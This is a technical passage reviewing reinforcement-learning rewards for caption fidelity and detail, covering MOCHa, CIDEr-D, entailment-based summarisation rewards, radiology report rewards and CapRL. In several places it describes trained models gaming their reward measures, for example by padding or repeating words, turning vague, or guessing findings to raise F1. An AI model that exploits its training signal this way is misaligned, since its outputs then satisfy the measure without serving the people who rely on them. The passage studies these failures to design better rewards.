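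Before adding the KL term, they subtracted the average reward for each photograph's captions from the reward of each caption. If the ten captions of the cat averaged 0.60, the black-cat caption's 0.35 would become −0.25, and the KL term would lower it to −0.37. PPO then makes that caption less probable. Without the subtraction, a mediocre caption of an easy photograph could receive a higher reward than a good caption of a difficult one.

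They froze the image encoder, the part of the captioner that turns a photograph into numbers, and trained only the part that writes, so any improvement has to come from better use of visual information the captioner already had. Their main test case was BLIP-Large, a captioner from 2022. Its training took 1,200 rounds and used 120,000 sampled captions of at most 12,000 photographs, about a tenth of the training set.

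The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5, and $\beta$ ranged from 0.004 to 0.06 depending on the captioner. In the notes to their code, Ben-Kish and colleagues advise monitoring the KL distance during training and keeping it at or below about 5 for BLIP-Large. At the default $\beta$ of 0.06, a distance of 5 lowers the reward by 0.3.

### What CIDEr measures

Ben-Kish and colleagues also report CIDEr, which the MOCHa reward does not include. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how close a caption is to what most people write about an image. They distinguish this from quality, because the caption people like best is often not the most typical one.

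CIDEr splits each text into all its runs of one to four words. It weights each run by how often it occurs in the text and by how rare it is across the whole set of images. In a set of 5,000 images, a phrase that occurs in the references of 50 gets a rarity weight of log(5,000/50), or 4.6. One that occurs in the references of half the images gets only 0.7. For runs of $n$ words, the weights form a vector $g^n$ for each text, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the caption and its references $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

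$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(\hat c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(\hat c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}.$$

The final score averages this over the four values of $n$.

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes CIDEr-D, the commonly used version of CIDEr. To guard against captions written to exploit the measure, CIDEr-D limits the credit for repeating a phrase and multiplies the score for each comparison by $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in length between the caption and the reference. A caption 5 words too long keeps 71 per cent of its credit, one 10 words too long keeps 25 per cent, and one 20 words too long keeps less than half of one per cent. *CIDEr-R* (2021) points out that the length penalty forces a captioner trained on the score towards the length of the references, and that the captioner learns to repeat words to reach that length.

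Chen and colleagues also scored an extra human caption for each test image against five others. On the scale that Ben-Kish and colleagues use, the human captions scored 85.4, while BLIP-Large scored 138.4 before any reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the test images differ, but BLIP-Large scores higher because it is better than people at producing the typical caption, not because it describes photographs better.

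### The effect of each term

To find out what each part of the reward does, Ben-Kish and colleagues trained BLIP-Large again with parts removed. They tested each version on about 5,000 COCO photographs:

| Reward | CIDEr | Named objects that are invented (%) | Contradiction probability | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 138.4 | 2.3 | 0.244 | 0.679 |
| Both terms | 139.6 | 2.1 | 0.206 | 0.682 |
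| Descriptiveness only | 142.3 | 2.8 | 0.249 | 0.691 |
| Fidelity only | 132.9 | 1.5 | 0.174 | 0.660 |
| Both terms, no KL penalty | 98.9 | 1.4 | 0.135 | 0.620 |

When trained with only one of the two reward terms, the captioner improved on that term's goal and got worse on the other. The combined reward reduced contradictions about half as much as the fidelity reward alone, and invented objects a quarter as much, but it slightly raised CIDEr and BERTScore, which the fidelity reward alone had lowered.

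The sampled captions show the difference more clearly than the averages. For a photograph of a boy with an umbrella beside some livestock, the captioner trained only for descriptiveness mentioned the umbrella and the animals but called the boy a woman. The one trained only for fidelity wrote "That are some very nice people who are very fun to view them", which avoids contradiction but describes almost nothing. The one trained for both wrote "A young man with a large umbrella next to a herd of animals".

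Surprisingly, the captions in the last row of the table were vaguer than those under the fidelity reward, even though the reward still included the descriptiveness term at full weight. For a painting of oranges, a bowl, a candle and a pitcher, this captioner, trained without the KL penalty, wrote "a painting of some items". The version with the penalty named the pitcher, the oranges and the candle. Ben-Kish and colleagues suggest that, without the penalty, the contradiction score is the easiest part of the reward to over-optimise.

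The averages in the table support them. With equal weights and no KL term, the reward is $0.5\,(1 - 2p) + 0.5\,F_1$. This is 0.596 for the starting model, 0.635 for the model trained on both terms, 0.656 for the one trained only on fidelity, and 0.675 for the one with no KL penalty. The last model has the highest reward, though its captions are the vaguest. Its BERTScore is 0.06 lower than that of the model trained on both terms, which lowers the reward by 0.03, but its lower rate of contradiction raises the reward by 0.07.

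This assumes that the published BERTScores are on the scale used in training. Doubling the scale's range narrows the gaps to about 0.01 but leaves the combined version below the other two. So the KL penalty preserves much of the detail in MOCHa's captions, and the descriptiveness term, at equal weight, is too weak to preserve it alone.

That is a fragile arrangement, because the KL penalty only preserves detail that the starting model already produces.

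### Changing the weight and the captioner

A higher $\alpha$ gives fidelity more weight relative to descriptiveness. A rise of 0.1 in the contradiction probability cancels out a BERTScore gain of about 0.07 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.6 at $\alpha = 0.75$.

Ben-Kish and colleagues trained BLIP-Large with $\alpha$ set to values from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ rose, contradictions and BERTScore both fell on held-out photographs, so the captions became more faithful but less descriptive. CHAIR and CIDEr, which were not part of the reward, showed the same tradeoff. At intermediate values, the captioner still beat the starting model on both fidelity and descriptiveness.

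Caption length followed the weight too:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per caption | 20.4 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |

The direction is what we would expect from how precision and recall are calculated, but the figure for $\alpha = 0$ is hard to reconcile with the other results. COCO references are usually about ten words long, so CIDEr-D would reduce the score of a 20-word caption by about three quarters. Yet the version trained only for descriptiveness had the highest CIDEr score. The word counts may come from captions generated with different settings.

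The same reward, with $\alpha = 0.5$, also worked on three other captioners:

| Captioner | CIDEr | Contradiction probability | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Base | 87.5 → 91.3 | 0.206 → 0.176 | 0.557 → 0.576 |
| BLIP-Large | 138.4 → 139.6 | 0.244 → 0.206 | 0.679 → 0.682 |
| BLIP-2 | 144.3 → 144.3 | 0.207 → 0.199 | 0.684 → 0.684 |
| GIT-Base | 128.1 → 128.4 | 0.284 → 0.221 | 0.656 → 0.657 |

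Contradictions fell for all four models, by between 4 and 22 per cent. CHAIR scores also improved for all four, as did scores on OpenCHAIR, which Ben-Kish and colleagues built to cover many more kinds of object. Only BLIP-Base became noticeably more similar to the references. The other three improved in fidelity with no clear loss of similarity, although BLIP-2 fell by a little over 2 per cent on SPICE, a measure that compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions.

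BLIP-2 improved least, perhaps because it had fewer errors to correct. Before any reinforcement learning, its captions contradicted the references about as rarely as BLIP-Large's did afterwards (0.207 against 0.206), and they contained fewer hallucinated objects. Switching to the stronger captioner therefore reduced these errors at least as much as training with the reward did.

The gains carried over to other photograph collections. On Flickr30K, BLIP-Large's contradiction probability fell from 0.335 to 0.296, while CIDEr rose from 73.2 to 73.6. On CC3M, contradictions fell by 12.9 per cent and BERTScore rose by 1.4 per cent.

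Ben-Kish and colleagues also compared MOCHa with TLC-A, a method that leaves the captioner's weights unchanged and avoids naming COCO objects when the captioner isn't confident about them. On BLIP-Large, TLC-A did better on CHAIR: 1.9 per cent of the objects it named were invented, compared with 2.1 per cent for MOCHa. But TLC-A barely changed the contradiction probability, which was 0.241, compared with 0.206 for MOCHa. Each method did best on the measure closest to its own design. The contradiction result still counts in MOCHa's favour, because an invented colour or action can contradict a reference without involving any object on CHAIR's list.

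### Details that the references don't mention

Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge that the contradiction score doesn't directly penalise neutral statements. A caption can therefore mention a phone that isn't in the image with little or no reduction in $r_f$, as long as no reference contradicts it.

BERTScore closes very little of this gap. The word "phone" has no exact counterpart in the references, so it lowers precision, but only slightly. In the 18-word embellished caption of the cat, a word whose best match has a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1 lowers precision by less than 0.03. Mentioning a window that is in the image but not in the references would lower it by about the same amount. Neither term uses the image, so neither can distinguish a true addition from a false one when the references don't cover it. Ben-Kish and colleagues list this reliance on text as a limitation.

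More detailed references would leave fewer gaps, but text-only checking would still be unreliable. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) studied captioners trained to write long descriptions. They split each generated caption into claims and used Google's language model Gemini to label each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral given a detailed description of the image. For 20 images per captioner, people also checked the claims against the image itself.

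In ten of twelve comparisons, Gemini labelled a higher share of claims as contradicted than people found to be wrong, often about double. For one version of the captioner PaliGemma, Gemini's figure was 41.6 per cent and the human figure was 20.4 per cent. In the other two comparisons, both for the small captioner TinyLLaVA, Gemini's figure was well below the human one. In one of them it was 38.1 per cent, against 52.1 per cent for people. The human samples are small, which explains some of the variation.

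These captions are much longer than MOCHa's and the entailment model is different, so the error rates don't apply directly to MOCHa. But false alarms of this kind in a reward would train a captioner to drop true details, and misses would let it keep false ones. A drop in the measured contradiction rate is therefore weaker evidence of better fidelity than it seems, especially after training on that measure.

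### How short references limit detail

COCO's annotators were instructed to write reference captions of at least eight words that describe all the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. MOCHa's standard for how much detail is enough comes from these references.

This limits the reward because adding true detail to a caption can lower its descriptiveness score. If a caption exactly repeats a ten-word reference, its precision, recall and F1 are all 1 before rescaling. If it then adds ten more words of true detail, each with a similarity of 0.5 to its closest match in the reference, recall stays at 1, but precision falls to 0.75 and F1 to 0.86.

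Having several references helps less than one might expect when a caption's score is its highest match with any single reference. If one reference mentions the laptop and another the cup, a caption that mentions both is more complete than either reference, but copying one of them scores higher.

Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of twelve systems from a 2015 COCO captioning competition, using the share of each system's captions that people rated at least as good as a human one. The correlation with this share was 0.89 for BERTScore's recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. Although twelve systems is a small sample, the result suggests that F1 is a weak measure of caption quality because it includes precision, which penalizes captions for words the references lack.

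Rewarding BERTScore recall alone would remove that penalty, but it would also encourage the model to pad its captions, since extra words could only help. F1 is therefore safer for training, even though recall was the better measure of finished systems. Those systems dated from 2015, before BERTScore existed, so they hadn't been trained to exploit it.

The ceiling matters little for one-sentence captions, because the references are about as detailed as the captions are meant to be. It matters much more for current captioners, which can write several hundred words. In their 2026 work on detailed captions, Nguyen and colleagues built the reward around object counts and treated BERTScore and METEOR as optional additions.

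Yanuka and colleagues, several of whom had worked on MOCHa, also moved away from similarity measures. They object that these measures penalise valid differences in phrasing and conflate overlap with accuracy. They instead measure descriptiveness as the share of claims in a detailed reference that the caption covers.

They used it to test another remedy, editing the training captions instead of the reward. They had each captioner answer questions about its training images several times, then removed or made vaguer any caption detail that it got wrong in more than 20 per cent of its answers. After training on the edited captions, LLaVA-7B wrote 55 words per caption instead of 109. By human judgement, the share of false claims fell from 33.4 to 17.1 per cent, but coverage of the reference also fell, from 48.1 to 31.8 per cent.

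## Checking summaries and medical reports against their source

Ben-Kish and colleagues compared captions with other captions because an entailment model for text cannot process a photograph. A summary's source is text, so an entailment model can check the summary against it directly. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used this check as the reward for training news summarisers. The reward had no term for detail, and only a KL penalty kept the summaries informative. That worked fairly well for one-sentence news summaries. Medical reports need stronger protection against omissions, because leaving out a finding can harm a patient.

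### Rewarding entailment by the article

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, divide factual errors in summaries into two kinds. Their example is an article about a magnitude-4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A summary that places the earthquake in central Italy contradicts the article. They classify a summary that adds a death toll as neutral towards the article, which reports none. MOCHa's contradiction score mostly misses errors of this second kind. Roit and colleagues' reward covers both kinds because it uses the probability that the article *entails* the summary, and that probability falls when a summary contradicts the article or adds unsupported claims.

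For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

Before weighting, the first term is 0 when the classifier gives a probability of 1 that the article entails the summary, −0.11 when the probability is 0.9, and −4.6 when it is 0.01. The second term is the KL penalty, where $\pi_0$ is the summariser after ordinary training on reference summaries. The classifier is a version of the language model T5 with 11 billion parameters, and the largest summariser is the same size. This stage of training needs articles but no reference summaries.

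Roit and colleagues used a weak-penalty version, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a sampling temperature of 1, and a strong-penalty version, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a temperature of 0.3. A low temperature favours words that are already probable, so the sampled summaries vary less. Because the versions differ in both penalty and temperature, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. In further runs that varied the two separately, lowering the penalty or raising the temperature increased entailment and reduced similarity to the references.

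The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much protection this gives to detail. Because the reward is a logarithm, the exponential in that formula turns it back into a probability:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The exponent is 9 for the weak penalty and 4 for the strong one. Two summaries with the same entailment probability therefore keep their original odds, however much they differ in detail.

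Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to mention the earthquake's magnitude as to leave it out, and the classifier gives the summary with the magnitude a probability of 0.90 and the one without it 0.99. Under the strong penalty, the more detailed summary is still more likely, at odds of 1.4 to 1. Under the weak penalty, the odds fall to 0.85 to 1, so the vaguer summary becomes more likely. If a summary has an invented death toll and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.05, it becomes over 100,000 times less likely relative to the vaguer one under either penalty. Both penalties therefore allow training to remove clear inventions, and they differ mostly in how they treat true details that the classifier is slightly unsure about. These figures describe the optimum, which real training only approaches.

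### Results on news summaries

The main test used XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles. Each article's opening sentence serves as the reference summary, and the remaining sentences serve as the text to be summarized.

Roit and colleagues measured similarity to these references with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Researchers usually report each as an F1 score. Huang and colleagues show the weakness of such counts with the sentences "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". The second sentence contains all six words of the first and adds only "not", so ROUGE-1 is 0.92 although the sentences contradict each other.

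A summariser could also satisfy an entailment reward by copying sentences from the article, so Roit and colleagues measured copying in two ways. *Coverage* is the percentage of the summary's words that also appear in the article. *Density* is roughly the average length of the passages copied word for word. A summary consisting of one copied 20-word sentence would have a density of about 20.

For the largest model, the results were:

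| Model | Entailed summaries (%) | ROUGE-1 | Coverage (%) | Density | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Trained on filtered references | 74.5 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 0.81 | 20.7 |
| Strong penalty | 83.2 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 0.91 | 20.1 |
| Weak penalty | 94.7 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 0.98 | 17.7 |

The second row is a baseline that uses the same classifier without reinforcement learning. Roit and colleagues removed every training example whose reference the classifier labelled unsupported, then trained in the ordinary way on the remaining 60 per cent. The strong-penalty version scored higher than this baseline on both entailment and ROUGE-1, so the classifier was more useful for reinforcement learning than for filtering.

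Copying doesn't explain the gains, since density stayed below 1. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by the same group's models had a density of about 5. The higher coverage means the summaries took more of their words from the article, as one would expect if they contained fewer invented names and numbers.

The weak-penalty summaries were 18 per cent shorter and overlapped less with the references, which could mean that training removed either useful content or hallucinations.

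### Why readers preferred the shorter summaries

To find out, Roit and colleagues took 100 test articles and had three people rate each summary. The raters answered yes or no to questions about whether the summary was understandable, whether the article supported everything in it (attribution), whether it captured a main idea (salience) and whether it left out unnecessary details (conciseness). Almost every summary was understandable. The percentages of "yes" answers to the other questions were:

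| Summaries | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |
| Starting model | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Strong penalty | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Weak penalty | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

The model with the lowest ROUGE score did best on all three, and the first row shows why. Less than a quarter of the references passed the attribution test, because a journalist's opening sentence often contains a name, a number or a job title that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A summariser trained on such sentences learns to guess these details. Some guesses match the reference and raise the ROUGE score, so a model that stops guessing loses overlap even though its summaries have improved.

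The ratings are less conclusive about descriptiveness because no question covered how much of the article's important content the summary conveyed. A summary could omit every secondary fact and still be rated salient, since it only had to capture a main idea, and omitting facts could only help its conciseness. The ratings therefore show that summaries still captured the main point after training, but not how much else they included.

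The weak-penalty version's gains in attribution, salience and conciseness are too large to attribute to chance. Roit and colleagues' margins of error, about 5 percentage points, treat all 300 ratings as independent, although three ratings of the same summary are not. But the conclusion would hold even with only 100 independent ratings per model.

The summaries did lose some detail during training. Roit and colleagues tracked the strong-penalty model's summaries of 200 articles and examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases, the new summary had dropped a detail, such as the "suspicion of manslaughter" on which two people had been arrested. In 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, so that two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". In another 16, the main claim had changed. Precision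 rewards encourage models to omit or generalise details, though here this often removed something false.

The raters were also much stricter than the classifier, which accepted 94.7 per cent of the weak-penalty summaries. Of the 39 summaries that most raters considered unsupported, 28 contained only a small invention, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a post he had held but the article didn't mention. The classifier, also a language model, may have accepted this because his job appeared in its training data, and training the summarizer with the classifier can't remove errors that the classifier accepts.

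### When a KL penalty is enough

The penalty protects detail best when the starting model already writes at the right level of detail and most of that detail is supported. Roit and colleagues also trained on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, where the classifier already accepted 94.1 per cent of the starting model's output. Training with the weak penalty raised this to 99.4 per cent. ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.2 points and length by 4 per cent, from 27.7 to 26.6 words, because there was little unsupported detail to remove.

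Model size also affects summary length. When Roit and colleagues applied the strong-penalty settings to a T5 with 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the references while their entailment rate rose. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed their average length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the penalty for drifting towards them is higher. This explanation fits the formula for the best policy, in which a near-perfect entailment probability can make a bland summary the most likely output if $\pi_0$ already gives it a reasonable probability.

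A reward can also narrow what a text covers without reducing it to almost nothing. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summaries of a person drawn from several sources. When the reward was the log-probability of a correct label in a prediction task, the summaries concentrated on the person's activities and included little from the other sources. Details that barely changed the probability added almost nothing to the reward, just as supported details add almost nothing to an entailment reward.

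Keeping roughly the starting model's level of detail may be acceptable for a one-sentence news summary. But a KL penalty discourages dropping a victim's age or the cause of death according to how probable each detail was at the start, regardless of its importance. MOCHa also relied on its KL penalty to keep captions specific, even with a separate reward for descriptiveness. If certain omissions are serious, or the starting model already omits too much, the reward has to measure completeness directly and give it enough weight.

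### Checking entailment in both directions

The simplest extension is to also run the entailment check in reverse. The original check counts a claim in the summary as correct if the source entails it, which measures precision. The reverse check counts a claim in the source as covered if the summary entails it, which measures recall.

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to write doctors' notes from conversations with patients, rewarding both factual fidelity and descriptiveness. Before training, GPT-4o extracted the clinical claims from each conversation. In each training step, Llama wrote three notes for the same conversation, and GPT-4o extracted the claims from those notes too. DocLens, an evaluation method based on a language-model judge, then calculated precision and recall, and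 the reward was their F1 score multiplied by ten. The method needed no human-written notes.

| Test set | Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of conversations as in training | Before | 84.4 | 64.6 |
| | After | 89.9 | 69.2 |
| ACI-Bench, not used in training | Before | 88.6 | 65.2 |
| | After | 90.8 | 69.7 |

Precision and recall rose together on both sets. The gains are modest, and the test used the same measure as the reward. Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the two models' ACI-Bench notes. It chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, but chose each model's notes about equally often for factuality. The trained model's notes still missed about 30 per cent of the extracted claims. Some of those claims may not belong in a note, so the ideal recall could be below 100 per cent.

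Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to general-purpose summarisation in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They had a language model score summaries for faithfulness, completeness (the share of key facts included) and conciseness, and averaged the three scores. They then trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text in a pair more probable relative to the worse one and needs no new samples during training. Faithfulness rose from 86.4 to 93.1 per cent, completeness from 58.3 to 61.4 and conciseness from 45.0 to 65.9. Completeness improved least, perhaps because scoring for conciseness discourages including more facts.

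*SUMONE* (2026) measures completeness by reconstruction. It trains a model to summarise an AI agent's history, hides blocks of that history and rewards a summary for how well the hidden blocks can be reconstructed. A judge gives each reconstructed block a precision and a recall score, and the reward is the average sum of the two minus a penalty for length:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

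where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $|S|$ is the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed. The length penalty is there because a summary could otherwise score well by preserving most of the original. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) similarly combines an F1 score over topics with a separate reward for length.

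### Matching the findings in a radiology report

A chest X-ray report describes what a radiologist sees and notes which abnormalities are absent. The source is an image, so most rewards compare the generated report with the one a radiologist wrote. Overlap in wording is a poor measure of accuracy because much of the text is routine. A generated report could score well by repeating all the normal findings and still miss a collapsed lung.

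Training that favours precision can leave a model with low recall. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, retested a 2019 model whose reward combined CIDEr with a measure of clinical accuracy. It had the highest precision of any model they tested, 66.4 per cent, but its recall was only 18.7 per cent, meaning that it missed more than four in five of the abnormalities in the radiologists' reports.

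Miura and colleagues based their reward on entities, which are medical terms for diseases and parts of the body. A program extracts the entities from the generated and reference reports and calculates F1 from the matches. This method ignores negation, so "The left-sided pleural effusion has increased in size" and "There is no left pleural effusion" match on the entities "pleural" and "effusion", although only the first means there is fluid around the lung.

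A second version of the reward therefore adds an entailment model. For each entity, this version compares the sentence containing it with the most similar sentence in the other report. A matching entity counts only if the two sentences don't contradict each other, and an entity without an exact match can still count if the similar sentence entails the one containing it. This version rejects both matches in the effusion example. An entailment model trained on other medical text was right on only 53.3 per cent of sentence pairs from radiology reports, and adding 6,000 automatically labelled pairs from radiology reports to its training raised this to 77.8 per cent.

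The full loss gives a weight of 0.495 to this factual reward, 0.495 to BERTScore and 0.01 to ordinary word prediction. To score the results, a separate program called CheXbert checked which of five common conditions each report said were present. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, the results in per cent were:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
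| With CIDEr | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| With BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| With BERTScore and entity matching | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| With BERTScore, entity matching and entailment | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

The models in the last two rows have the same F1 but suit different uses. For every 100 conditions present according to the radiologists, the model trained without entailment correctly reported about 73, along with 85 that were not present. The model trained with entailment correctly reported 65, along with 64 that were not present. Adding entailment removed about 21 false findings but also 8 true ones.

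The many false findings arise partly because training on F1 encourages a weak model to guess. If the generated report contains $g$ entities, the reference report contains $n$, and $c$ of them match, F1 is $2c/(g+n)$. Adding an entity with a chance $p$ of matching changes the expected score to $2(c+p)/(g+n+1)$, which is higher if $p$ is greater than half the current F1. These models had entity F1 scores of about 0.4, so they could raise their expected score by mentioning anything with more than about a 20 per cent chance of matching.

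Miura and colleagues report an F1 gain of 22.1 points over an earlier system, but only 12 of those points came from the rewards, which raised their model's score from 44.7 with word-prediction training alone to 56.7. Two radiologists compared 100 reports from the BERTScore version with those of the earlier system. They preferred the BERTScore version in 36.5 per cent of cases and the earlier system in 12 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. Radiologists did not evaluate the factual rewards.

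Reference reports have a fault similar to that of the XSum references. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with a previous one, so rewarding similarity to their reports teaches a model to make up comparisons. Miura and colleagues' model never received the previous X-ray, but one of its reports stated that the lung volumes were lower than before. Later systems either remove these comparisons from the references or supply the earlier image and report as input.

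### Later radiology rewards

In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) replaced the general entity matcher with RadGraph, a program that extracts entities and the relations between them, such as the link between an effusion and the left lung. Across two collections of reports, scores for correctness and completeness rose by up to 14.2 and 25.3 per cent.

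RadGraph F1 includes recall, but rewarding it doesn't guarantee complete reports. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model with several rewards, each with a KL penalty of 0.01. Rewarding a strict version of RadGraph F1 cut the average report from 207 to 93 characters, and F1 for the conditions that CheXbert detects fell from 49.0 to 34.1 per cent. This is surprising because F1 usually doesn't penalise guesses heavily. A possible reason is that stock phrases about normal findings often match the reference report exactly, while descriptions of unusual findings almost never do. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the decline.

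RadCliQ, a composite reward, worked much better. It combines RadGraph F1, BERTScore and a comparison of the conditions each report mentions, weighted so that the score agrees with radiologists' judgements. With this reward, reports averaged 171 characters and the CheXbert score rose to 57.0. With BERTScore alone as the reward, the CheXbert score was almost as high, at 56.5, and reports averaged 206 characters. Gundersen and colleagues also scored the reports with GREEN, a language-model judge that they kept out of the reward. The GREEN score rose from 29.1 to 32.7 with RadCliQ and to 33.1 with BERTScore.

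In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called UniRG-CXR in two steps. The first used a RadCliQ-style reward without a KL penalty. The second added a language-model judge that counts clinical errors, with a reward of $1/(\text{errors}+1)$. Going from one error to none raises this term by 0.5, while going from four to three raises it by only 0.05. The second step also added a KL penalty of 0.03, measured from the policy produced by the first step. This is a more promising use of the penalty than relying on it alone, because it keeps the model near a policy already rewarded for matching the findings in the references.

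Four radiologists rated the reports for completeness and accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, and counted clinically significant errors:

| Model | Completeness | Accuracy | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 3.38 | 3.81 | 0.533 | 1.283 |
| MedVersa | 3.54 | 3.88 | 0.433 | 1.183 |
| GPT-5 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| UniRG-CXR | 3.98 | 4.32 | 0.292 | 0.875 |

Liu and colleagues' model did best on every measure, but its advantage was mainly in avoiding false findings, of which it made a third fewer than the next-best model. It made only a tenth fewer omissions, and these still outnumbered its false findings three to one. The radiologists' ratings are stronger evidence than the automatic scores, although the radiologists agreed only moderately (0.54).

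Some reward terms address only fidelity. A radiology report gives observations in its *findings* section and conclusions in its *impression* section. *RadHiera* (2025) includes a term that is 1 if every condition in the impression also appears in the findings, and 0 otherwise. This discourages unsupported diagnoses, but an impression that mentions no conditions also scores 1.

The right balance also depends on the purpose of the examination. Screening usually calls for high recall, so that few abnormalities go unnoticed, while a test to confirm a diagnosis may call for high precision. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, made the balance adjustable after training. The clinical part of their reward is

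$$R(\lambda) = \lambda \cdot \text{precision} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{recall}.$$

They drew a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each training example and gave it to the model as an input. A single model therefore learned to write for different balances between precision and recall, and a hospital could choose one without retraining. As $\lambda$ rose, precision increased and recall fell. F1 was highest at $\lambda = 0.3$, where precision was 50.5 per cent and recall 65.6 per cent. The strongest earlier system in their comparison had higher precision, 54.9 per cent, but recall of only 46.8 per cent.

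The results also depended on how the rewards were used in training. Adding the clinical reward to a basic version of the method raised precision from 39.2 to 59.0 per cent but left recall at about 33 per cent. Recall rose to 65.6 per cent only when Chen and colleagues also compared each report's reward with those of other reports for the same image, as GRPO does. All these figures are based on whether each of 14 labels is present or absent, so a report can score perfectly even if it gives the wrong size or location for an abnormality.

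## Measuring detail by the questions a caption can answer

Fourteen labels cover many of the important findings in a chest X-ray, but ordinary photographs have no such list, and reference captions leave out many true details. Descriptiveness can also be measured by how much someone could learn about a picture from its caption alone. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure as a reward. A second model sees only the caption and answers questions about the image, and the caption's score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. For example, a caption that mentions a red frisbee lets the model answer "What color is the frisbee?"

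### From questions to a reward

Before training, a large vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about each image. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The captioner writes several captions for an image, without access to the questions.
2. A text-only language model receives one caption and one question, with the answer options in random order, and picks an option.
3. A program gives 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not.
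4. Steps 2 and 3 are repeated for $N$ questions drawn from those about the image, and the average is the caption's reward.
5. GRPO makes captions with above-average rewards for that image more probable, subject to a KL penalty.

For a caption $c$, the reward is

$$r(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[A(c, q_k) = a_k\big],$$

where $A(c, q_k)$ is the option the text-only model picks for question $q_k$, $a_k$ is the correct option, and the bracket counts as 1 when they match.

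Suppose the photograph of the cat comes with five questions, each with four options. They cover the cat's colour, what the cat is doing, what the table is made of, what is next to the cat, and the cup's colour. "A cat on a table" answers none of them, so the text-only model guesses and scores 0.25 on average. The detailed caption answers the first four, so the model guesses only the cup's colour and scores 0.85 on average. Unlike precision, this reward favours the detailed caption, and it needs no reference caption.

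The random order matters because language models tend to prefer some answer positions over others. Xing and colleagues found that drawing more questions per caption during training improved the captions. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 47.3 with one draw to 48.4 with four, and was 48.3 with eight.

### Choosing the questions

Xing and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write five questions for each image. Some questions, such as what colour a banana is, are easy to answer without the image, so a correct answer is not evidence that the caption is good. To remove these, they had the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer every question four times with the image and four times without it, and kept only those it usually got right with the image and wrong without it. This left about 75,000 images, including photographs, charts and documents. In a smaller experiment, training on the discarded questions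 lowered the average score by 1.1 points.

The filter also limits the questions mostly to details that a model of the captioner's size can make out, because the captioner too started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Questions about details the captioner could not see would have rewarded lucky guesses.

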